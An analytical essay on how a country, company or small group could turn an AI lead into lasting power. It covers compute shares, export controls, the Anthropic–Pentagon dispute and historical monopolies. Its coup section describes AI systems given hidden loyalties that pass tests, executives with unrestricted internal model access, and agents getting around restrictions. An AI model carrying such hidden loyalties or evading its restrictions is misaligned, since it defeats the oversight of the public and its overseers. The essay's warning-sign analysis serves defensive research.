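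They came closer to agreement about compute. Kokotajlo conceded that if Israel had a six-month lead in AI but only a twentieth of the world's compute, the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly. So even on his view, a country that leads in ideas but has few chips is unlikely to pull away.

If a country pulled far ahead, it might make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson's main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Other countries could eventually copy the leader's technology, but that would not give them the territory it had occupied. Davidson is unsure whether a country could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of world output.

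#### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers how a company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive capital, far too much for the company to buy.

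The company could instead buy $1 trillion of machines that build more machines. If they doubled in number every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled every year, the company would have to keep its monopoly for nine years to reach the same value. Davidson bet against monthly doubling, though he later wrote that it seemed more plausible after a burst of progress in AI software. He considers the outcome unlikely but possible. One advantage a company has over a country is that a single management can refuse every sale that would help rivals.

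The four big platforms plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is close to Davidson's first trillion, but that spending is on data centres, which can't build more data centres.

### What would be visible

The most direct sign of a country outgrowing the others would be a rising share of world output, but that sign would be slow to appear. If American output grew 3 percent a year relative to everyone else's, its share would take 37 years to rise from 25 to 50 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would take six. A large and persistent difference in growth rates would therefore give years of warning before the share looked alarming.

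Exchange rates also distort the share. If the dollar fell by 10 percent against all other currencies, the American share would fall from 25 to about 23 percent even if production everywhere stayed the same. A factory in Germany counts towards German output even if an American company owns it and takes the profit, so analysts should track what a country's firms own abroad as well as what the country produces.

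A leader's refusal to sell its best technology abroad would be a more worrying sign, because Davidson's route to dominance depends on that refusal. So far, American policy has mostly favored selling abroad. The consulting firm BCG (2026) reports that the US government promotes exports of chips, models, cloud services and software as a package. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, argued for spreading American-run compute around the world to crowd out Chinese technology.

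There has been at least one exception. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released the safeguarded version of its Mythos model, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for all customers. BCG attributes the order to security concerns, and Anthropic has since released newer models, so this was probably not an attempt to outgrow other countries. But it showed that Washington can withhold a leading model at very short notice and will accept lost sales at home to do so.

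Deliberate decoupling is harder to interpret, because followers do it as well as leaders. China, for example, is replacing American chips with its own mainly because it fears losing access to them. Cutting exports rather than imports is some indication that a country is a leader trying to block diffusion, not a follower trying to reduce its dependence.

Automated industry would be the best evidence that rapid growth had become physically possible. According to BCG, China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. China still has about half as many robots per worker as the United States, but at current rates it should overtake the US by 2030. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed task, and people still build and repair them. A better measure would be how long a group of factories takes to copy its own equipment with little human labour, but nobody publishes that figure.

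### Scoring national AI power

Several organisations combine many such measures into one score for each country. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), produced for Stanford University, compares 36 countries. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, scores 25 countries on five technologies, including AI. BCG compared the United States and China with some smaller AI powers.

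| Index | Components | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 edition | 42 indicators in eight pillars, from research and infrastructure to public opinion and diversity | Four senior team members chose the weights; users can change them | For 2023: United States 70.06, China 40.17, United Kingdom 27.21 |
| Harvard, AI section | Eight pillars, including private funding, publications, notable models, supercomputers and internet use | Funding and publications 20% each; algorithms, compute and data 15% each; model accuracy 10%; two others 2.5% each | United States well ahead; China and Europe roughly level |
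| BCG, 2026 | 19 indicators of capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute | Equal weights within most of the six groups | United States ahead; China narrowing the gap in compute |

All three put the United States first, but that depends on what they count and how they weight it. In the Stanford data for 2023, American companies attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment and Chinese companies $7.76 billion, while China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. Suppose an index used only these two indicators, giving the leader in each 100 points and the other country a proportional score. The United States would get 100 for investment and about 33 for patents, and China would get about 12 for investment and 100 for patents. The United States would lead 67 to 56 if the two indicators had equal weight, but China would lead 65 to 60 if patents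 made up 60 percent of the total.

Both sets of weights are defensible. An analyst would choose the first if they expect money to decide the contest, and might choose the second if they expect inventions to decide it. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, ranked countries by how well they use AI in their economies and placed China first and the United States tenth.

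Adjusting for population also changes the order. Fattorini and colleagues rank Luxembourg first per head, ahead of Singapore and the United States. That ranking may be useful for judging how well a government has prepared its citizens, but it doesn't mean Luxembourg is about to outgrow the rest of the world. BCG doesn't adjust for population, because competition to supply AI depends largely on scale.

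Revisions to an index can look like real changes in the countries it ranks. The 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 edition ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025), probably because Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues had revised the indicators in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025). The newer edition gives the United States 78.60 points for 2024 and China 36.95. Between the two editions, the American lead grows from 30 points to 42 in a year, but some of that growth may come from the new method.

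The scale can also hide a country that is pulling away, because most of these indices score each country in proportion to the leader. If a follower's compute fell from 90 to 75 percent of the leader's, it would lose 15 points. If it fell from 10 to 1 percent, it would lose only nine, even though the leader would have gone from having ten times as much compute to a hundred times as much. Sytsma avoids this problem by measuring gaps on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts the same.

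### How much compute each country has

Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) gives the same shares for April. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts the two countries' combined share of the compute for frontier AI at 90 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figures match those from Pilz and colleagues' search of public records, which missed most of the world's capacity. If Chinese owners hide more of their systems than American owners do, the 15 percent figure understates China's share.

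Other measures give very different gaps. BCG counts more than 50 gigawatts of data centres in the United States at the end of 2025 and 31 in China, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. But many of those data centres do ordinary computing rather than AI work. BCG also cites an analysis by the research group Exponential View that puts American AI compute at eight times China's.

The choice of measure affects BCG's index, whose compute score averages total data-centre capacity and legal access to the best American chips. Even with the lowest mark for chip access, 0.5, China would score about 0.56 against 1 for the United States. If BCG replaced total capacity with Exponential View's ratio, China would score about 0.31. BCG used total capacity because comparable figures for AI compute don't exist for enough countries. For the same reason, Rosenbach and colleagues counted the supercomputers on a public ranking,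 which they admit is an imperfect substitute.

China's heavy use of AI makes the low estimates of its compute more puzzling. BCG expected China to process more than half of the world's tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, in the second quarter of 2026. China could do this with little compute if its models were small and efficient. Its models are cheap to use, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 costing $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. China might also have more chips than public records show.

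### The United States, China and the European Union

The next table compares the two leaders with the European Union. The EU's InvestAI is one of the largest sovereign AI programmes outside the two leaders, meaning programmes that a state directs or finances for national ends. The share of AI clusters comes from the same incomplete public records as before.

| | United States | China | European Union |
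|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW | 12 GW |
| Share of known AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 5% |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (all of Europe) |
| Main source of money | Technology companies: over $400 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Technology companies: $63 billion in 2025; state funds | InvestAI: €200 billion over several years |
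| Industrial strength | Chip design; about twice China's robot density | 54% of new industrial robots in 2024 | ASML's chipmaking machines |
| Power over firms | Strong legal powers, used unevenly | The Communist Party sets long-term strategy | Money and regulation, across 27 countries |

The European Union is not close to pulling away. Its InvestAI programme includes 19 "AI factories", which are shared supercomputers with user support. But BCG expects the largest American cloud companies to spend more than three times the whole programme's budget in 2026 alone. In early 2026, Mistral, the leading European model developer, had about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Europe does better in science, and Bianchini and colleagues found that it produces a large share of the research combining AI with supercomputers. This helps European countries follow the leaders, and ASML's monopoly gives them some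 power to slow others down, but neither starts a self-reinforcing lead.

Chinese models trail American ones by only about half a year, a smaller gap than the two countries' compute would suggest. The United States has far more compute and money for AI, while China is installing robots faster and building more of the physical industry that rapid growth would need. This difference matters for Davidson's argument because the United States is more likely to pull away if AI software is the bottleneck, while China is more likely to do so if factories are.

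BCG suggests that cheap models and fast adoption could become self-reinforcing for China. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a company in Brazil can download one and run it on its own computers without paying its developer or sending it data. Widespread downloads could therefore spread Chinese technology, and perhaps Chinese standards, without giving Chinese laboratories the revenue and data that would widen their lead.

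#### Can the state make firms obey?

Davidson's route requires a government to make its companies give up profitable sales, so a country's ability to pull away depends partly on the state's control over them. Segal describes the Chinese Communist Party as firmly in charge, though companies' interests don't always match its own. He considers the stability of the relationship between the party and companies one of China's competitive advantages. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces.

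Chinese companies have also made sacrifices for national goals. BCG reports that major firms have not been allowed to use American chips that Washington had agreed to sell them. One was ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is Nvidia's largest Chinese customer.

Washington has powerful tools as well. ARI's *The Weakest Link* describes how the government used a declared energy emergency to speed up the supply of power to AI data centres. But its relations with AI labs are less predictable. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal warns that such conflicts could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American AI.

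Neither China nor the United States currently uses its power in the way Davidson describes. China could order its labs to keep their models secret, but most of the labs publish their weights for anyone to copy. The United States restricts some chips and occasionally a model, but it wants its companies to sell abroad. A Chinese order to stop releasing open-weight models would be a significant change, particularly if those models had just taken the lead.

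#### Programmes that depend on a larger power

A sovereign programme can make a country look stronger than it is. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty by dividing the compute a country controls by all the compute it uses. A country that uses two units and controls both scores 1, while a country that controls 50 of the 100 units it uses scores 0.5, although the second can do much more. To pull away, a country needs both a high sovereignty score, which shows how well it could withstand being cut off, and a large amount of total compute, which shows how much it can do.

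The United Arab Emirates is building a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to nearly half of the European Union's total data-centre capacity in 2025. The project is linked to American companies, and if Washington stopped the supply of chips, the campus would gradually fall behind, even though its buildings and power stations would remain.

### What export controls do to the gap

Export controls on chips widen a leader's advantage at first, because the follower has less compute for training and research. But they also protect the follower's chipmakers from competition, since customers who can't buy the best foreign chips have to buy domestic ones. The controls can therefore narrow the gap later.

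Suppose the leader has five times the follower's compute, and both would triple their compute each year without controls. If controls limit the follower to doubling, the leader has about 11 times as much after two years. But if the follower's new chip industry then lets it quadruple its compute each year, the leader's advantage falls back to five times in less than three more years and keeps shrinking. Controls would therefore help the leader greatly if the contest were decided in the first two years, but might hurt it if the contest lasted a decade.

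China's response already looks like the start of such a reversal. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Western limits on ASML's machines and American design software exposed China's dependence and led Beijing to speed up its work on substitutes. State-funded data centres in China must now use only domestic chips. In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 model, adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, although it had trained the model at least partly on Nvidia's. China has replaced foreign chips first in serving customers, which is easier to move to weaker chips than training is.

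By mid-2026, the US government was allowing more exports of high-end chips, while the Chinese government was stopping major firms from using them. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (August 2026) that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre sales in China. Relaxing US export controls therefore looks less likely to end China's search for substitutes. Much AI software written for Nvidia's chips also has to be rewritten to run on Huawei's, and developers who have done that work have less reason to switch back.

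The lost sales don't prove that China can do without Nvidia, since Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to gain independence later. The evidence would be clearer if a Chinese developer trained a leading model entirely on domestic chips, and China then produced enough of them to train and serve the model's successors. If Chinese laboratories instead took longer to match each new American model while their compute grew more slowly, the controls would probably be widening the gap.

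### Secret programmes

A state that hoped to pull away might hide its most advanced work, so its public models and budgets could be misleading. Indices of national AI power are little help in detecting hidden work. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), for example, catalogues government-backed projects but leaves out the United States and China, which have 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI. It also includes only projects that governments have explicitly tied to national interests, so it would miss secret programmes.

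Physical inputs are harder to hide than budgets. Clancy and Naugle list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as the main requirements of national AI programmes. They point out that the newest AI equipment needs so much power and cooling that older data centres may need major upgrades to house it. Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and orders for electrical transformers may reveal a project before construction begins.

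These signs are better evidence of how much computing capacity a country has than of how it uses that capacity. A secret project with 100,000 advanced chips might draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. That is less than half a percent of China's data-centre capacity, so a government could place the project in existing cloud data centres without noticeable construction. A project that needed 1,000 megawatts, as much as the largest known AI data centre, would be much harder to disguise. Foreign analysts can also overlook a company that holds substantial compute. Rosenbach and colleagues point out that Abu Dhabi looks weak in AI when judged by venture capital, although it controls substantial computing power through the technology company G42.

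Analysts could look for several discrepancies. A country might make or import many more AI chips than its known data centres contain. Its leading researchers might stop publishing and attending conferences, as American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission before the atomic bomb. A laboratory's public models might stop improving while its compute keeps growing. Each has innocent explanations, such as stockpiling, new jobs or a failed training run, but several at once in the same country would justify a closer look.

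Insiders have exposed many secret programmes by leaking or defecting. Davidson and Kokotajlo agree that this would become less likely as AI systems took over the research. A government's secret lead could then be largest when only a handful of people knew enough to reveal it.

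## When does a commercial lead become power over others?

A company can earn enormous profits and still have to obey governments. Nvidia can sell its best chips in China only if the US and Chinese governments both allow it. Having the best AI doesn't free a company from government control either. In June 2026, a US order to cut off foreigners' access forced Anthropic to suspend its newest model for everyone.

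Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Profit and capability can help an actor do this, but they become power only when someone who would rather refuse has to comply.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A supercompetitor need not meet this definition, since a company could lead in AI for decades by selling good products without disempowering anyone. Even with second-rate AI, a government could repress its citizens because it already has police and prisons.

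Stead and Hobbs have most of the world's people in mind, so a seizure of power in the United States alone, which has about 4 percent of the world's population, would not meet their definition unless it spread. It is also hard to know that a position is irreversible until people have tried and failed to reverse it. An observer who wants early warning therefore has to watch how actors acquire power and begin to use it.

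| Route to power | Why others give way | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a supplier | Losing the service would cost them too much | Workable substitutes; time needed to switch; contract terms; government reliance on one supplier |
| Exclusive military or cyber capability | They cannot defend themselves | Who gets restricted models first, and for how long |
| Influence over government | Officials need the company's money, advice or taxes | Lobbying and election spending; AI companies' share of tax revenue |
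| Control of information | They do not know what is happening, or believe a slanted account | Reliance on one company's assistant; bias in its answers |

On every route, it also matters who inside the organisation can direct its most capable systems.

### When a supplier can refuse

Imagine two companies. Firm C sells customer-service chatbots, has 60 percent of its market and earns $2 billion a month. Several rivals sell similar chatbots, and switching takes customers two weeks. Firm D earns only $100 million a month, but it alone supplies an AI system that keeps several countries' power grids stable. Building and testing a replacement would take 18 months.

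Suppose each company cuts off all its customers. Firm C's customers lose $3 billion a month until they have switched, for a total of $1.5 billion. None of them come back, so Firm C gives up $36 billion of revenue over the next 18 months. Firm D's customers lose $400 million a month for 18 months, for a total of $7.2 billion, while Firm D gives up $1.8 billion of revenue. Firm C's customers therefore lose about 4 cents for each dollar of revenue it gives up, while Firm D's customers lose $4.

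Firm D could make a much more credible threat than Firm C, although a competition authority that looked only at market shares would worry about Firm C, which adds 3,600 points to its market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Firm D would have to use its threat carefully, because doing so would give its customers a strong reason to pay for a substitute, and a government might order it to keep supplying them.

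A rival product counts as a substitute only if it passes the customer's own tests, has spare capacity and does not rely on the same supplier as the product it replaces. Ten chatbots that all run on one company's model offer no protection against that company. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put the three companies' combined share at about 55 percent. On either figure, a laboratory that lost access to one of them could turn to the other two only if they had chips to spare.

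A leader can also act early to make others depend on it later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company could make a temporary advantage permanent by securing critical minerals or sites for power stations before others recognised their importance. Large purchases alone are weak evidence of such a plan, because AI companies need a lot of electricity. Exclusive rights to far more than the buyer could use would be more suspicious.

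#### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a recent test of how much power a supplier gets from being able to refuse a customer's demands. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts Anthropic's version of events from a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025, it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

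On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority agreed with Hegseth that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They considered its motives irrelevant because its ability to restrict the model was itself the risk.

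Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon did not accept them and chose to replace Claude, which suggests that it thought it had workable substitutes. The department began removing Claude earlier in the year, but the work was apparently unfinished about six months after the designation, since the September ruling allowed the removal to continue. This is rare evidence of how long a large customer needs to switch, although the lawsuits may have slowed the work.

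The government's power over Anthropic also had limits. Defense News reports that the company puts its losses in the billions of dollars, but its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down the other designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

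On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its September ruling, arguing that the majority had stretched a law against hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, an American company that keeps a veto over military uses of its model will risk losing the military as a customer.

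Analysts comparing suppliers' contracts should check which uses the supplier can forbid and how much notice it must give before ending service. A customer that is allowed to keep running the model on its own computers after a dispute is much less exposed than one that reaches it through the supplier's servers.

### Capabilities that only one side has

A company or country with a unique military or cyber capability can have power over others even without customers. Cyberattacks are especially useful against automated forces because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, the attacker can gain control of the weapons. Suppose two armies have 100 drones each. If one destroys 50 of the other's drones, it leads 100 to 50, but if it takes over those 50 instead, it leads 150 to 50.

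Whether a lead becomes power over others depends partly on how long the leader has exclusive access to a capability. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, so most of what a leader's model can do now should be widely available by the middle of next year. But an attacker might need exclusive access for only a few days.

Who gets a restricted model first is better evidence of power over others than the restriction itself. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. If they use it to repair widely used software, people who have never had access to the model become safer too. If only one army had the same model and kept the flaws it found secret, that army would gain much more power over others. Useful evidence would include who the early users are, whether they include allied governments or competitors, and how soon software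 makers learn of the flaws.

### Influence over officials and voters

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending shows that the industry wants influence, but it doesn't show how much influence the industry has gained. The two groups also work against each other, and a single company's spending would be more worrying if nobody were funding the other side.

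Governments may also come to depend on AI companies for revenue. 80,000 Hours argues that governments now have a financial reason to keep people healthy and employed, because workers pay taxes. If AI replaced most workers and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear, and officials might find it hard to oppose the companies. The United States is far from this situation. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue, while corporate income taxes from all industries supplied about 11 percent. A large shift between those shares would be easy to see in public accounts.

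Control of information could make the other routes to power harder to notice. 80,000 Hours worries that people will rely on AI advisers whose answers subtly favour the companies that made them, because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. It also imagines a company using AI to prepare a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress. It is unclear how well such campaigns would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

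In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the chatbot's instructions. The interference was crude, and users noticed it almost immediately because the answers were so odd. To find a subtler bias, an auditor could ask an assistant to assess hundreds of imaginary mergers twice, once with its maker as the buyer and once with a rival in that role, and compare the answers.

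### The AI Power Disparity Index

Market shares and spending totals don't record who gives way to whom. In 2025, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed an index that would. They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 described power as a relation in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. For each pair of actors, their index would record six things:

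- **Bases** are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or compute.
- **Means** are the ways A uses them to influence B.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability of each action.
- **Cost to A** is what A pays to exert influence.
- **Cost to B** is what B pays to comply.

Suppose a laboratory has a 70 percent chance of supporting a new AI law. Its cloud provider opposes the law and hints at higher prices, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The provider's power over that decision is 50 percentage points.

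Kim and colleagues have not applied the index to real actors. The next table is a rough attempt to apply it to the Pentagon dispute, using the facts in the court reports.

| Dimension | Pentagon's power over Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Military contracts; procurement law | A model already in military use |
| Means | Demanding all lawful uses; blacklisting | Forbidding some uses |
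| Scope | Anthropic's usage restrictions | The Pentagon's uses of AI |
| Degree | High for most restrictions; apparently none for the last two | Low, since the Pentagon chose to replace Claude |
| Cost of exerting influence | Replacing Claude; lawsuits | Billions in lost business, by Anthropic's account |
| Cost of complying | Giving up its two remaining limits | Doing without Claude for two kinds of task |

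Even in this well-documented case, an analyst can only guess the degree, because calculating it would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without pressure.

Kim and colleagues would keep the six dimensions separate for each pair of actors, and could then add up an actor's relationships to get an overall profile. They have not chosen a formula or weights, and they warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. For these decisions, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's views and revise their answers until the answers stop changing. The index would need regular data on each actor's resources and influence, including some rough proxies, such as the number of press releases an actor issues as a measure of how far it shapes the political agenda.

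Kim and colleagues' proposal covers only the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow for building an index. They sort actors into academia, civil society, the technology sector and government, and judge informally that the technology sector is gaining power over the rest. Those groups are too broad to identify a supercompetitor, because an index for the whole technology sector would not show one laboratory pulling away from the others. Kim and colleagues say a final version could divide the sector into individual companies.

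They also define the cost to B inconsistently, as the cost of complying in the text but as the cost of refusing in a diagram. The cost of refusing matters more for dependence. Firm D's customers might comply with a demand that cost them $1 billion, because refusing would cost them $7.2 billion.

A harder problem is that Kim and colleagues limit the index to power that an actor exercises. A supplier that could shut down an electricity grid but has never threatened to would score low. That may be reasonable for studying how power has shifted, but an early warning system has to include power that nobody has used yet.

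### Could a small group seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Past coups needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Real conspirators choose one another carefully and influence each other, so these figures only illustrate why needing fewer people could make a coup much easier.

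Davidson and his co-authors identify several ways a small group could get AI systems to help it gain power. For example, a head of state might have military AI built to obey him personally. The clearest warning signs would be instructions that put an official's orders above the law, and a command system in which one person could activate large numbers of weapons. An official could make such a change openly by presenting it as a way to make the armed forces faster or more reliable.

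Developers could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. The systems would behave normally in tests but, when they had the chance, further the interests of someone such as the company's chief executive. According to 80,000 Hours, these systems could pass the loyalty on to models they help to build, and it could eventually reach systems used by governments and armies. Outsiders would have little chance of seeing this directly, but they could see whether independent auditors have access to the training process and whether many agencies buy AI descended from the same company's models.

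A third possibility is exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next system, and gradually use it to gain power for themselves. This scenario is hypothetical, but it suggests several questions to ask a laboratory:

- How many people can use its best internal model without the usual safeguards?
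- Can one person grant that access, or must several people agree?
- Who outside the group can read the records of what the model did?
- Does any large share of its compute go to projects that the board doesn't know about?

Laboratories don't routinely publish the answers, which matter even for an ordinary product. In the Grok incident, one unauthorised change altered what the public read.

The argument that AI could enable a coup is strongest if AI has already replaced many soldiers and officials, which has not happened. 80,000 Hours also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that a group that took over one government would still be far from controlling the world. But it adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. Low automation across an army is therefore only partly reassuring, and analysts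 should separately check how automated the forces near the capital and the systems that carry orders are.

### Who could resist?

A company is unlikely to turn a commercial lead into open control over a large state soon, because governments have courts, police and armies, which even the richest laboratory lacks. American officials have also shown that they will cut off a laboratory's foreign customers or stop using its products. A small country that relied on foreign AI for its hospitals, banks and tax collection would have fewer options, because its laws might not apply to the supplier.

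State power doesn't protect people if officials are the ones seizing power. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to let the government use its model for mass surveillance of Americans, so its power to refuse was also a check on the state. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to take over but easier for officials. Having fewer suppliers that can refuse the government is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

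Suppliers can also restrain a laboratory. Amazon, Google or SpaceX could stop providing Anthropic with computing power if Anthropic tried to coerce its customers. This check works only if the suppliers find out in time and are willing to lose the income. It is weaker for Google, which owns its data centres and designs its own chips, and it would weaken for Anthropic if it gained more control over the computing equipment it uses.

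Staff may be a more immediate obstacle. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees were supporting Altman, but they could have used the same threat against him. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders of companies and countries have always relied on such coalitions, and that loyal AI systems could make those coalitions unnecessary.

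Rivals limit a leader's power by offering customers an alternative, and their models may help auditors find hidden loyalties in the leader's models. Unreliable AI could also deter a plot to seize power, because the conspirators' own systems might act against them. A laboratory whose agents sometimes get around their restrictions, as OpenAI's did in September, would take a great risk by relying on them to overthrow a government. But safety research that makes AI more obedient would weaken this deterrent, unless developers also trained the systems to refuse unlawful orders.

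80,000 Hours expects politicians, the media and voters to defend their own power if they can tell what is happening. Much of what they learn about AI companies comes from employees, so if AI did most of a company's research, they would need another way to check who directs its AI systems.

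## How can false alarms and missed warnings be avoided?

An observer can mistake a temporary leader for a supercompetitor, or fail to recognize a real supercompetitor until rivals can no longer respond. People have made both mistakes. There are good records of what observers expected and what happened with IBM, Japan's chipmakers, the United States when it was the only nuclear power, and Google.

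### IBM in computers

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* (Dale, 1969) reports that the department put IBM's share at 74 percent and wanted to break up at least part of the company. IBM's lead also seemed to fund its own growth. Its research budget of more than $200 million a year exceeded the value of all the computers that any one rival shipped, according to *IBM* (Reason, 1974), which summarises the evidence in the lawsuits. IBM replied that the industry had barely existed 20 years earlier and already had more than 60 manufacturers.

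Figures in Time's *The Colossus That Works* show IBM's share falling from 60 to 40 percent during the 1970s, though Time apparently defined the market more broadly than the Justice Department did. IBM still grew by 13 percent a year, so the industry must have grown by about 18 percent a year for IBM's share to fall that far. Much of the extra growth came from smaller, cheaper machines than IBM's. Sales at Digital Equipment, the leading maker of minicomputers, rose from $265 million to about $4 billion in ten years. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, call this indirect entry, in which a new kind of computer grows up in its own market before challenging the established kind. An observer who compared IBM only with other makers of large computers would have missed this competition.

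The government dropped its case against IBM in January 1982 as "without merit". *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (Feder, 1982) reported that IBM's dominance had eroded by then. Scholars still disagree about whether the lawsuit contributed. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) that fear of the courts made IBM leave room for other firms. His best evidence is that IBM began selling software separately from its computers after its general counsel warned that it would lose in court if it had to defend selling them together. That decision helped create an independent software industry.

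Wu also thinks this fear helps explain why IBM let Microsoft sell the personal computer's operating system to other manufacturers. This is less certain, because IBM had also had bad experiences managing such software itself. The economists Robert Crandall and Charles Jackson doubt that a case the government abandoned could have changed the industry much, but Wu points out that they ignore the separation of software from hardware.

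### Japan in memory chips

*Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a Defense Science Board report by a panel of Pentagon advisers, warned that the United States was losing its lead in semiconductors and that technological leadership would "soon reside abroad". The panel argued that American weapons depended on superior electronics, which depended on chips, and that a country could lead in chips only by making them in large volumes. The most important high-volume product was DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. American companies that sold DRAM to others had once held nearly the whole market but by then had less than 5 percent. Japanese chipmakers were also investing about 35 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, compared with 20 percent for American chipmakers.

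Japan lost its lead in DRAM after a convincing rise. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that Japan's peak share rose over five successive generations of DRAM, from 41 percent to 71, 92, 96 and finally 98 percent. Few leaders in AI have a record like that. Yet Japan's share of all DRAM sales, which was above 70 percent until about 1990, had fallen to around 10 percent by the time Chuma and Hashimoto (2008) wrote *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*.

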